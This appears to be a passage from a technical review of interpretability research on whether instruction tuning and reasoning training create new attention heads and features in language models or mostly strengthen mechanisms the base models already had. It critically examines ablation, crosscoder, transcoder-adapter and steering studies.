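| Heads and prompts | 3B base | 3B tuned | 8B base | 8B tuned |
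|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration heads, demonstrations | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instruction heads, instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Instruction heads, demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Demonstration heads, instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Post-training roughly doubled the effect of the instruction heads and changed their depth. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions lay several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads, but in the tuned models the two groups lay at almost the same depth.

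Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the demonstration heads unchanged and adds another mechanism for inferring the task. Their evidence for the first claim is that the number of shared heads did not change and that the heads' activations were no more similar between the two kinds of prompt after tuning than before. But the demonstration heads' effect also nearly doubled in the 3-billion-parameter model, so these heads did not stay the same in every model.

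The case for an added mechanism is weaker still because the base models can follow these instructions. With the five instructions that worked best for each model, the OLMo-2-7B base model answered 82.4% of the questions correctly and the final model 83.6%, compared with about 15% to 17% without an instruction. The gap was larger in Llama 2, at 58.2% for the base model and 77.2% for the final model. However, instruction vectors from the OLMo base model were less effective than those from its tuned versions. Their effectiveness increased after SFT and again after DPO, but changed little after RL. The base model may spread the same work over more heads, in which case a vector built from 20 heads would capture less of it.

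The team also added the tuned models' instruction vectors to the base models. Three of the five base models then did the tasks nearly as well as the tuned models did with the same vectors, while the two small Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. In the three that succeeded, the later layers could already use what the tuned heads produce. As with the entity-tracking heads, this doesn't show whether the base models have heads that produce it.

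### Instruction vectors from the base model to DPO

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier token in the prompt, the one that ends the instruction. They used the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models. Some tasks come in pairs with the same question but different instructions, for example to give an adjective's antonym or its comparative form.

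They saved the residual stream at the end of the instruction, deleted the instruction, and copied the saved vectors from one or two layers onto a filler token before the question. The right answer then rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. This worked at all three stages, so the base model also stores the instruction at a single position before it reads the question. A linear classifier could tell the tasks apart from these vectors with over 98% accuracy at every stage, although differently worded versions of one instruction may still share words that identify the task.

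Training changed which layers matter. The paper lists the ten best layers or pairs of layers for each task. On the four paired tasks in the 1-billion-parameter model, the SFT and DPO lists share six to nine entries, while the base and SFT lists share none on two tasks, one on another and two on the last. Because the SFT and DPO lists agree so closely, the shift is unlikely to be only noise, and most of it occurred during SFT.

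Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that copying two layers together helps more than the sum of their separate effects, and that post-training doesn't change this. Their significance tests don't support this. Each sample is scored 1 if the joint effect exceeds the sum and 0 if it doesn't, yet the published t-statistics are about −1,000 or lower. With 100 samples, values like these would result from comparing the average score with 50 instead of 0.5. A statistic of −985, which recurs in the tables, would then mean that the joint effect exceeded the sum in only half of the samples.

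Their boldest claim is that the vectors act as "circuit selectors", determining which attention heads later layers use, and that instruction tuning is necessary for this. To support it, they traced the strongest attention links from the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Heads in the first two layers were active in nearly the same pattern across tasks, while the pattern in later layers differed.

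But the tracing involved no interventions, and two tasks with different answers might well use different late heads anyway. The published similarity scores compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, so they don't measure the difference between tasks. The paper also reports the pattern in all its models, including the base model, so it seems unlikely that the pattern requires tuning.

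### A new job or an old one?

The strongest argument that attention heads already did this job before instruction tuning comes from an experiment that didn't measure attention. When Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 on responses with the instructions deleted, it began to follow instructions. The training data contained no instruction verbs, so it can't have taught a head to look for them. Heads may still have changed as a side effect, but the pretrained model already had most of what links a response to an instruction.

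The shifts in layers and in head lists are the best evidence for the other reading, but they don't establish it, because an old head can enter such a list just by becoming slightly stronger, as in the knowledge-conflict study. Davidson and colleagues compared instruction heads with demonstration heads within each model, but the two readings predict different results for a comparison between models.

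If the tuned model's 20 instruction heads rank just below the top in the base model, tuning only raised their rank. If they have no effect there, researchers could give the base model's heads the tuned model's inputs. Any head that then produces the tuned output already had its function before tuning, while the others gained theirs during tuning. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours the view that tuning strengthened heads that already had this function and that act at different depths.

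### Attention lost to the user's text

Instruction tuning can also weaken a model's use of the text that a user supplies. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the base and tuned versions of eight models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to retrieve it. In six of the models, the tuned version with its chat template recalled less than the base version. All eight tuned models did better without the template. In the worst case, recall fell from 100% in the base model to 84.7% in the tuned one, and removing the template brought it back to 99.3%.

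The weights are the same with and without the template, so tuning did not destroy the retrieval mechanism but made it less effective after certain tokens. This supports the interpretation that tuning modified a mechanism the pretrained model already had.

The evidence that attention causes the loss is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that adding the template shifted one middle-layer head's attention from the user's text to the opening words of the reply. They had picked the head that, without the template, attended most to the user's text, so its attention to that text was likely to decline somewhat in any other condition. Attention to the user's text also declined in models that still retrieved every sentence.

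Better support comes from an intervention that reduced the attention of selected heads to everything except the user's text. This raised recall in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. The team chose the strength of the intervention on this same test. On a reading task that also requires arithmetic, the score fell from 46.2 to 45.8.

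Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this bias from SFT data, where many questions can be answered from memory. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three public datasets depended on the user's text. When they marked those instructions with a special token during SFT and added the token to test prompts, recall in a Llama 2 model rose from 34% to 70%. Most other gains were much smaller, and in one case recall fell by about one percentage point.

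Later work suggests that part of the change happens after the heads retrieve the information. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had models classify words as living or nonliving and repeated each word four times. By the fourth time, the base models' preference for the right answer grew by 5.0 to 6.9 points of log-probability. Most tuned models gained less, and two got worse. Yet in most models of both kinds, attention to the word's earlier occurrences was above chance.

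Ren and Wang then ablated the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the gain. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while ablating random heads left it at 6.12. In the tuned version, ablating the ten heads barely changed the gain, which fell from 2.05 to 1.97. They conclude that both kinds of model retrieve the earlier occurrence, but something in the tuned models filters it before it affects the answer.

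Such a filter could be a new mechanism, but they haven't located one. In tuned models, attention hardly predicted the gain, so ranking heads by attention may pick the wrong ones. Also, only the tuned models received the chat template, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the template alone can weaken a model's use of earlier text.

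## Attention heads that become active after reasoning training

Instruction tuning seems mostly to strengthen heads that the base model already used. Reasoning training is a better candidate for creating new ones, because it changes the output far more. A model that used to answer in a paragraph may now write thousands of tokens, check its work and start again. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that such training produces "novel, functionally specialized attention heads". The models' circuits do change, but the paper's own ablations give little reason to think that the heads are new.

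### Circuits at every hundredth step

Park and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in maths. They trained one copy with SFT on written-out solutions to maths problems, another with GRPO on the same dataset, and a third with GRPO on grade-school problems. They also studied two public models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1.

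The researchers saved their own models every 100 training steps and extracted a circuit from each checkpoint, using edge attribution with integrated gradients on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, then filtered out the weaker edges among them. A head counts as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

| 1.5-billion model | Heads in the baseline's circuit | Emergent heads |
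|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 56 | – |
| Distilled by DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| SFT | – | 34 |
| GRPO, same maths data as SFT | – | 19 |
| GRPO, grade-school problems | – | 20 |

About two thirds of the baseline's active heads, and all of its active MLPs, were still active in the distilled model, which had roughly 37 old active heads and 32 new ones. The shared heads made up about 42% of the heads active in either model, compared with about 10% expected for random sets of the same sizes drawn from the model's 336 heads. Park and colleagues therefore describe distillation as adding to the existing machinery without replacing it.

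SFT and GRPO differed in how long the new heads lasted. Under SFT, half of the new heads were present at the first checkpoint, after 100 steps, and almost all of them stayed until the end once they appeared. They were mostly in the middle and late layers, whereas the distilled model's new heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and removes those that don't help. They saw similar dynamics in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

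The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times higher for SFT than in the main GRPO run, so it may explain most of the difference in counts, rather than the training method. In another GRPO run, with a learning rate half that of SFT, the new heads still appeared and disappeared as the reward changed.

### Removing the new heads

Park and colleagues tested whether the new heads matter by setting the output of five to ten of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they removed heads found only in the baseline's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers on two years of AIME, the easier AMC competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

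| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| 1.5B | New | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5B | Baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.5B | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| 7B | New | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| 7B | Baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |
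| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. Chance alone moves the score by much more. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the same model scored from 18.3 to 36.7 depending on the random seed. The drop on AIME 2025 is larger, at three problems, but on AMC and GPQA, removing the newly active heads hurt the model less than removing the heads it had supposedly stopped using after training.

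In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues take the general improvement after some ablations as a hint that certain heads confuse the model, but the intact model's score is a simpler explanation.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 52.3 over repeated runs of this model, with a standard deviation of 6.3. DeepSeek reported 55.5, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 40.0 was probably an unlucky run, and all three ablated versions scored about the same as the intact model normally does.

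Park and colleagues describe their scores as averages over several responses per problem. But every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, as it would be with a single response per problem.

The zeros for the trivia heads need a different explanation. That group probably included a few heads that the model needs for almost any text. Park and colleagues suggest that the smaller model is too sensitive to ablation, but its sensitivity depends on which heads are removed. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed heads from the same model, starting with the least important, and accuracy on grade-school maths halved only after about 40 of the 336 were gone. When Mishra instead ordered the heads by the size of their weights, removing 40 left an accuracy of 1.2%.

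### The SFT result and the missing control

Park and colleagues report a stronger result for the model they trained with SFT. Removing around ten of its new heads from the middle and late layers brought every benchmark score close to zero, and they report the same at several checkpoints. The published scores fell from 13.3 to 0 on AIME 2024, from 38.5 to 0.05 on AMC and from 56.0 to 0.10 on MATH-500.

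However, the three scores before the ablation exactly match those of the baseline, which had no reasoning training, so the published test seems to have removed the "SFT heads" from the baseline itself. If so, the baseline can't do maths without these heads, and they were missing from its circuit only because the extraction method failed to detect them. The ablation, which is the best evidence that the heads matter, would then also be the best evidence that they existed before reasoning training.

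Even if the collapse also occurs in the trained checkpoints, it wouldn't show that the heads are specialised for reasoning. A model that scores zero may have lost the ability to reason or to write a coherent sentence. The trivia heads also produced the same collapse in the distilled model.

Park and colleagues report no control with random heads from the same layers, which would help here because it can change the conclusion. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal damaged a copying task more than removing random or layer-matched heads did. It was much less clear that the damage was specific to copying. Compared with removing random heads, the extra damage to copying over an arithmetic task had a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun.

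Park and colleagues tried a gentler ablation on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing each head's output with an average. Ablating five new heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five baseline heads. They concluded that the method didn't distinguish well between groups of heads, and set the outputs to zero instead. The result could also mean that the two groups matter about equally.

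Other interventions on the baseline support the same conclusion. Removing the distilled model's new heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline lowered its AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6, and removing the baseline's own heads lowered it to 34.2. Halving the output of heads that had appeared under GRPO cut the baseline's AIME score from four problems to one and raised its MATH-500 score from 56.0 to 63.0. Amplifying the same heads by 30% also cut the AIME score to one problem and raised the MATH-500 score to 60.2. Because halving and amplifying these heads had such similar effects, it is hard to say what they do, but they were evidently active before GRPO.

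### The same weights, different heads

The circuit comparison is also confounded because the prompts changed along with the model. The baseline's prompts contained openings typical of its answers, such as "To determine the molecular", while the reasoning models' prompts contained openings like "Okay, so I have this problem" after the marker that starts the thinking section. A head that responds to the marker or to the more conversational style could enter the circuit even if training had not changed its weights.

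Park and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B, which users can switch between thinking and answering directly. With thinking off, the circuit contained every head it had with thinking on, plus many others. The weights are identical in both modes, so by the definition used for the trained models, turning thinking off would "create" many heads without any training. Similarly, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model produced a more complex circuit when the prompt left out the thinking marker.

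One head on the SFT list and both GRPO lists is in the first layer, so no earlier layer could have changed its input. Its weights or the token embeddings may have changed, later layers may use its output more, or the prompt may have contained different tokens. Extracting circuits from both models with both kinds of prompt would show how much the prompt contributes.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct had already been post-trained, and according to Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models descend from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, not the Instruct versions. A head that is active in the distilled model but inactive in the Instruct model might therefore have already been active in the base model.

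The cut-off can also create apparent changes. Under GRPO, heads that drift back and forth across it would look like heads that training activates and later deactivates. Such drift explains the SFT results less well, since heads that cross by chance shouldn't stay active for the rest of training. SFT probably caused a lasting shift, but half of it was already there at the first checkpoint, and a change of prompt would also produce an immediate and lasting difference.

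### Reinforcement learning and existing pathways

Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly optimises the use of knowledge and pathways the model already has, and they connect this to earlier findings that RL-trained models rarely go beyond what their base models can do. They also say that their measures capture how importance shifts among the components with the highest attribution scores, which is a more modest description than "emergent".

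Later work mostly agrees about RL. *Ghost Heads Across Training* follows Olmo 3 7B from pretraining through RL-Zero, which avoids the problem of an already tuned baseline by starting from the base model. RL made the model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but no more likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. Two independent tests indicated that RL had made diffuse changes across the whole model without reorganising individual circuits. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compared several pairs of models on maths and found that RL strengthened internal connections and made their activation more varied.

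Some heads that matter for reasoning are also easy to find before RL. *CircuitLens* (2026) zeroed each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the damage on reasoning text and other text. It found 47 heads sensitive to reasoning, and repeated searches gave nearly the same list, with overlaps of 0.89 to 0.92. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Much of the change that RL made to responses with an empty thinking section passed through heads that already attended to that section in the original model.

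The closest independent comparison of SFT and RL gives less clear-cut results. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and then continued with a variant of GRPO. They identified circuits by learning which heads to swap between prompts.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
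|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | – | – |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The RL model kept more of the original heads, as Park and colleagues would predict. But the SFT circuit shrank, and both trained models apparently had roughly a hundred heads that the original circuit lacked, so RL added more than a few. A more worrying problem is that the SFT figure is barely above chance, since a random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of the original circuit (last column, calculated from the circuit sizes). And because RL started from the SFT model, it would have had to restore many heads that SFT had just removed. Rojas Nunez and colleagues consider that possible, but unstable circuit extraction would produce much the same result, and they studied only one model.

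Mishra casts doubt on the idea of specialised reasoning heads more generally. In four models, including the two distilled ones that Park and colleagues used, Mishra could not separate a head's importance for reasoning specifically from its general importance. Pruning also worked worse when it protected the supposedly reasoning-specific components than when it protected the generally important ones.

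The evidence supports the claim that reasoning training changes which heads rank as important, and the change seems to last longer after SFT than under GRPO. The ablations don't show that any head gained a function it lacked before, and several of the "new" heads already affected the baseline's answers. Of the five meanings of "new", the evidence fits stronger circuits or old circuits with new inputs. A larger change remains most plausible in distillation, partly because steering the base model recovered so little of the distilled models' accuracy in the study by Venhoff and colleagues. Comparing lists of heads can't determine whether distillation causes such a change.

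## Features that appear after reasoning training

Researchers have also used features and steering vectors to compare reasoning models with their base models. Most of this work suggests that RL makes better use of what the base model already has. Distillation seems to add more, but most comparisons changed both the training data and the training method.

### One dictionary for three models

To compare SFT and RL directly, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT and RL versions. Each feature then has three directions, one per model, and the model attribution score is each model's share of their total length. For the RL model it is

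$$\text{MAS}_R = \frac{\|d_R\|_1}{\|d_O\|_1 + \|d_S\|_1 + \|d_R\|_1}$$

where $O$, $S$ and $R$ stand for the base, SFT and RL models, and $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a direction. If the lengths are 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4, the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the feature belongs mainly to the SFT model. A fully shared feature scores one third for each model.

The team trained its own SFT and RL models from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, for one epoch on the same 47,000 maths problems. GRPO rewarded the RL models for correct final answers, while the SFT models imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. In both cases most features were shared, but SFT produced many features with a high score for the SFT model, while RL produced few with a high score for the RL model. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar contrast.

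Several things other than the training method could contribute to this result. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The crosscoder's L1 penalty can also make a strengthened feature look new, and a larger change in the weights creates more opportunities for this error. Half of the crosscoder's training text consisted of reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the SFT model's writing more than the RL model's. Training may therefore have put little pressure on the dictionary to learn features that are active only in the RL model's own style of answer.

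Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 most model-specific features at each training checkpoint. The SFT lists stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next, while neighbouring RL lists shared almost no features until near the end. They interpret this as RL trying out many features before settling, much as Park and colleagues interpreted the heads that appeared and disappeared under GRPO. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separate crosscoders don't correspond. Also, if RL creates few specific features, its top 50 will include many near-ties that noise can reorder.

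### Do the RL features cause the improvement?

RL on maths also improved performance on other subjects. To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues took questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Fixing them at a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

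These percentages are less impressive than they look because the base model gets every selected question wrong, so its accuracy can only rise. Even a disturbance that merely scrambles its answers will correct some of them. With four options, choosing at random gives 25%, and always switching to a random other option gives 33%. Nine of the ten gains are 40% or less. The 56% gain, on the science benchmark SciQ, is harder to explain this way.

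The effects also appeared on two benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. One of them, PIQA, has only two options, so any change to a wrong answer from the base model corrects it. Amplifying random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone, but the paper does not report this control.

Some of the improvement may also come from answering in the right format. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, so it did no better than guessing. Its RL version scored 50.5%. The other base model, Qwen2.5-7B, already scored 77.6% before RL and scored 76.1% afterwards. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models have the necessary knowledge and that the features, even those that best explain RL's benefits, activate circuitry the models already have.

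### A sparse description of the change in the MLPs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, describe how training changed the MLPs' computation. They keep the reasoning model's attention layers but put the base model's MLPs back, then add a small transcoder beside each one:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

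The transcoder $T$ uses a sparse set of features to learn only what is missing from the base MLP's output. Each feature therefore describes a difference between the models, so researchers don't have to decide afterwards which features are new.

Hu and colleagues trained such adapters for two pairs of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. On text written by the distilled model, the base model's top prediction differed from the distilled model's at 39.2% of tokens. When the distilled model's MLPs were replaced with the base model's, its predictions differed from the original's at 28.5% of tokens, and adding adapters lowered this to between 9% and 14%. On reasoning benchmarks, the 32B model with adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B. The 7B model with adapters fell short of the distilled model by about as much as a model whose MLPs the team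 had fine-tuned directly, so the gap probably comes from the training data, which QwQ-32B had written.

This high recovery shows that the adapters describe the change well, but the base model may have lacked the abilities, because the adapters can learn new computations.

A language model sorted the features of one 7-billion adapter by the text that activates them.

| Type of feature | Share | Change in average accuracy when removed | Change in average length when removed |
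|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 48% | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |
| Maths, science and code | 37% | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| Behaviours typical of reasoning models | 9% | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |

With all its features, the adapter averaged 55.2% and 7,216 tokens per answer. The few reasoning features have by far the largest effect on answer length. Most of what distillation changed in the MLPs has no obvious connection with reasoning. These changes might reflect the teacher's vocabulary or small corrections to how the model handles maths notation.

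Hu and colleagues caution that a feature marks a changed computation, which may be new or may be an old output that training slightly rotated or rescaled. The method can't distinguish the two. It also takes the reasoning model's attention layers as given, so it would not describe any new mechanism there.

### Why the model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often produce words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" in the middle of their reasoning, and many people read this as a sign that the model is checking its work. In one case that Hu and colleagues traced, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had just reached 70, the correct answer to a competition problem, and its most likely next word was "Wait".

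The largest contributions came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. These "hesitation output" features depended on the base model's own representations and on "template" features, which are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no adapter feature that checked the answer or represented doubt. The parts that training added therefore seem to produce the hesitation without checking the answer, though the base model's MLPs might still do some checking that the analysis can't detect.

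To test this account, the team removed all 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and all 811 template features, together about 2.5% of the adapter. This cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 and did not change on the other three benchmarks. Adding the same features to the hybrid restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the answer length.

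| Features added to the hybrid | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Template only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation output only | 1.5 |
| Both | 5.5 |

Changing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623. Suppressing the features in the distilled model itself also shortened its answers, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy, so the circuit isn't merely a product of the adapter.

This is good evidence that post-training linked the prompt's formatting tokens to hesitation words. It fits what Ward and colleagues found for backtracking, where distillation gave an existing direction a new role. But it does little to show that the model gained a new ability to reason, since the model solves most of the same problems without the features.

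The template features affect more than hesitation. The hybrid averaged 29.4% on the four benchmarks, and adding only the template features raised this to 46.5%, about two thirds of the way to the full adapter's score. Answers grew only from about 1,240 to 1,500 tokens. Nearly a third of the hybrid's answers had become repetitive text, so these features probably help mostly by keeping the output coherent. Attributing all the accuracy an adapter restores to reasoning would therefore overstate what the model learned about solving problems.

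### Rebuilding a reasoning model by steering

Venhoff and colleagues tested the base model's own abilities more directly, because in their hybrid the base model writes every token and gets help only from steering vectors. They measure success as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

If a base model scores 51.9% alone and 68.1% with steering, and the reasoning model scores 74.7%, steering closes 16.2 of the 22.8 points between the two models, or 71% of the gap. If a handful of fixed vectors can do this, the base model must already contain most of the computations that the vectors trigger. Closing a large share of the gap is therefore evidence against a new mechanism.

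To build the vectors, the researchers averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. This gave 5 to 15 categories, such as breaking a problem down or performing a calculation. They then trained one vector per category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models disagreed. They also trained a small network to set the steering strength. When the reasoning model had been trained only with RL, the hybrid steered about 5% to 12% of tokens.

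The fairest comparison involves three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

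The gaps are nearly equal, so dividing by a smaller number doesn't explain the higher recovery for RL. Dividing by a small gap does affect the headline average of 76%, which includes a half-billion-parameter model whose gap on this test was only 9 points. For the two largest RL models, recovery on MATH500 was 50% and 60%.

Recovery depends on which steering vectors are used, how they are chosen, and where they are applied. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions gave a recovery of −8% for the smaller pair and 28% for the larger. The mechanism that determines where the base model needs steering could itself be new, and the experiment can't rule this out because it uses the reasoning model to choose those positions.

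Some of the gap may also be easier to close than it seems, because the base models got only a bare question-and-answer prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed with Olmo 3 how much a better opening can improve performance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of RL's gain on AIME problems. A single word can't contain a reasoning mechanism, so the base model must already have had the mechanism behind that improvement. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes RL as reordering tokens that the base model already favours, at a few points where the model is uncertain. Training only at those points, on the base model's own answers, matched or exceeded RL.

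Low recovery may only mean that fixed vectors are too crude, and it can also occur with RL. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on a model and all its RL checkpoints. Removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially reduced accuracy in maths, but adding those features to the starting model as a fixed vector recovered little of RL's gain. They suspect that reasoning needs a computation that changes from token to token. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery may be due to how they trained the vectors.

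### Features that track words

Reasoning traces are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let's", so a feature that is active on reasoning may simply detect these words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the training objective of sparse autoencoders favours such features.

Suppose a reasoning step adds a component of size 1 along one direction for the word "wait". It also adds components of size 0.1 along each of 100 other directions for the reasoning itself, which can take many forms. Both parts have the same total energy, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. A sparsity penalty that reduces every component by 0.2, to a minimum of zero, shrinks the component for "wait" to 0.8 and removes all 100 components for the reasoning.

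Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, including some that changed only slightly. For a distilled Llama model on maths traces, 77 of the 100 features responded, 46 of them strongly.

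Another language model tested 248 of the features that did not respond by looking for counterexamples. For each feature, it tried to write non-reasoning passages that activated the feature, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. It succeeded at both often enough that none of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

The standard is strict because the search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds and needed to find only three of each kind. It would help to know how many features for something simpler, such as French text, would meet the same standard. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen because they distinguish reasoning text, so reasoning could still be spread over many features.

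The objection applies most directly to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which reports that RL on hard problems can induce "qualitatively new reasoning-associated features". It counts 35 emerging features unique to hard problems, 5 unique to easy ones and 4 unique to medium ones. But it scores features by their activity on a preset list of reasoning words. The score is also a share of all features' activity, so a feature's score can rise because other features become less active. Hard problems were also the least useful for training, and the paper notes that they often strengthened surface patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry.

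The objection also weakens the behavioural labels in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found directions in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that increase or reduce reflection and backtracking. The directions clearly influence what the model writes, but they might do so by promoting the words that usually accompany these behaviours. The study includes no base model, so it offers no evidence that training created the directions.

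For the three main studies, the damage is uneven:

- **The three-model crosscoder.** The count of SFT-specific features doesn't depend on any claim about reasoning, but many of those features could represent the teacher's choice of words. Shi and colleagues argue that their generalization features don't depend on such words, because they chose them by their effect on answers. They did not test this by inserting words.
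- **The adapters.** The 9% share of reasoning features is doubtful as a measure of reasoning, since the labels come from the text that activates each feature. The hesitation result survives, because it is explicitly about the production of certain words.
- **Steering.** The names of the categories may be wrong, but recovery measures correct answers and doesn't depend on the names. If the vectors work by prompting the base model with a cue word, that is further evidence that the base model could already do the rest.

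Averaging over sentences may make the categories more reliable too. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a dictionary trained on averaged chunks of text recognised 66% of backtracking passages with the cue words removed, compared with under 5% for dictionaries trained on single tokens.

### Distillation or its data?

Two of the three methods directly compare RL with training on a teacher's solutions (distillation), and in both comparisons RL stays closer to the base model. The adapter results show that even in a distilled model, the most visible new behaviour relies on the base model's representations and contributes little to accuracy. The evidence that reasoning training creates new features is therefore much better than the evidence that it creates new reasoning mechanisms.

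The training data could explain much of the contrast, because standard distillation, unlike RL, trains the model on text it would seldom write itself. Yu and colleagues found no new features in on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own responses, which suggests that the source of the text matters more than the presence of a teacher. The figures from Venhoff and colleagues are consistent with this. Their hybrids needed help from steering vectors at 12% to 24% of tokens for the distilled models, about twice as often as for the RL models, although the number of vectors was no higher.

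Answer length is another difference. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors on traces of at most 2,048 tokens and gave the hybrid the same limit. Hu and colleagues report that answers from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model average about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 and 13,000 on AIME 2025. The training traces may therefore have contained few examples of checking and backtracking late in an answer.

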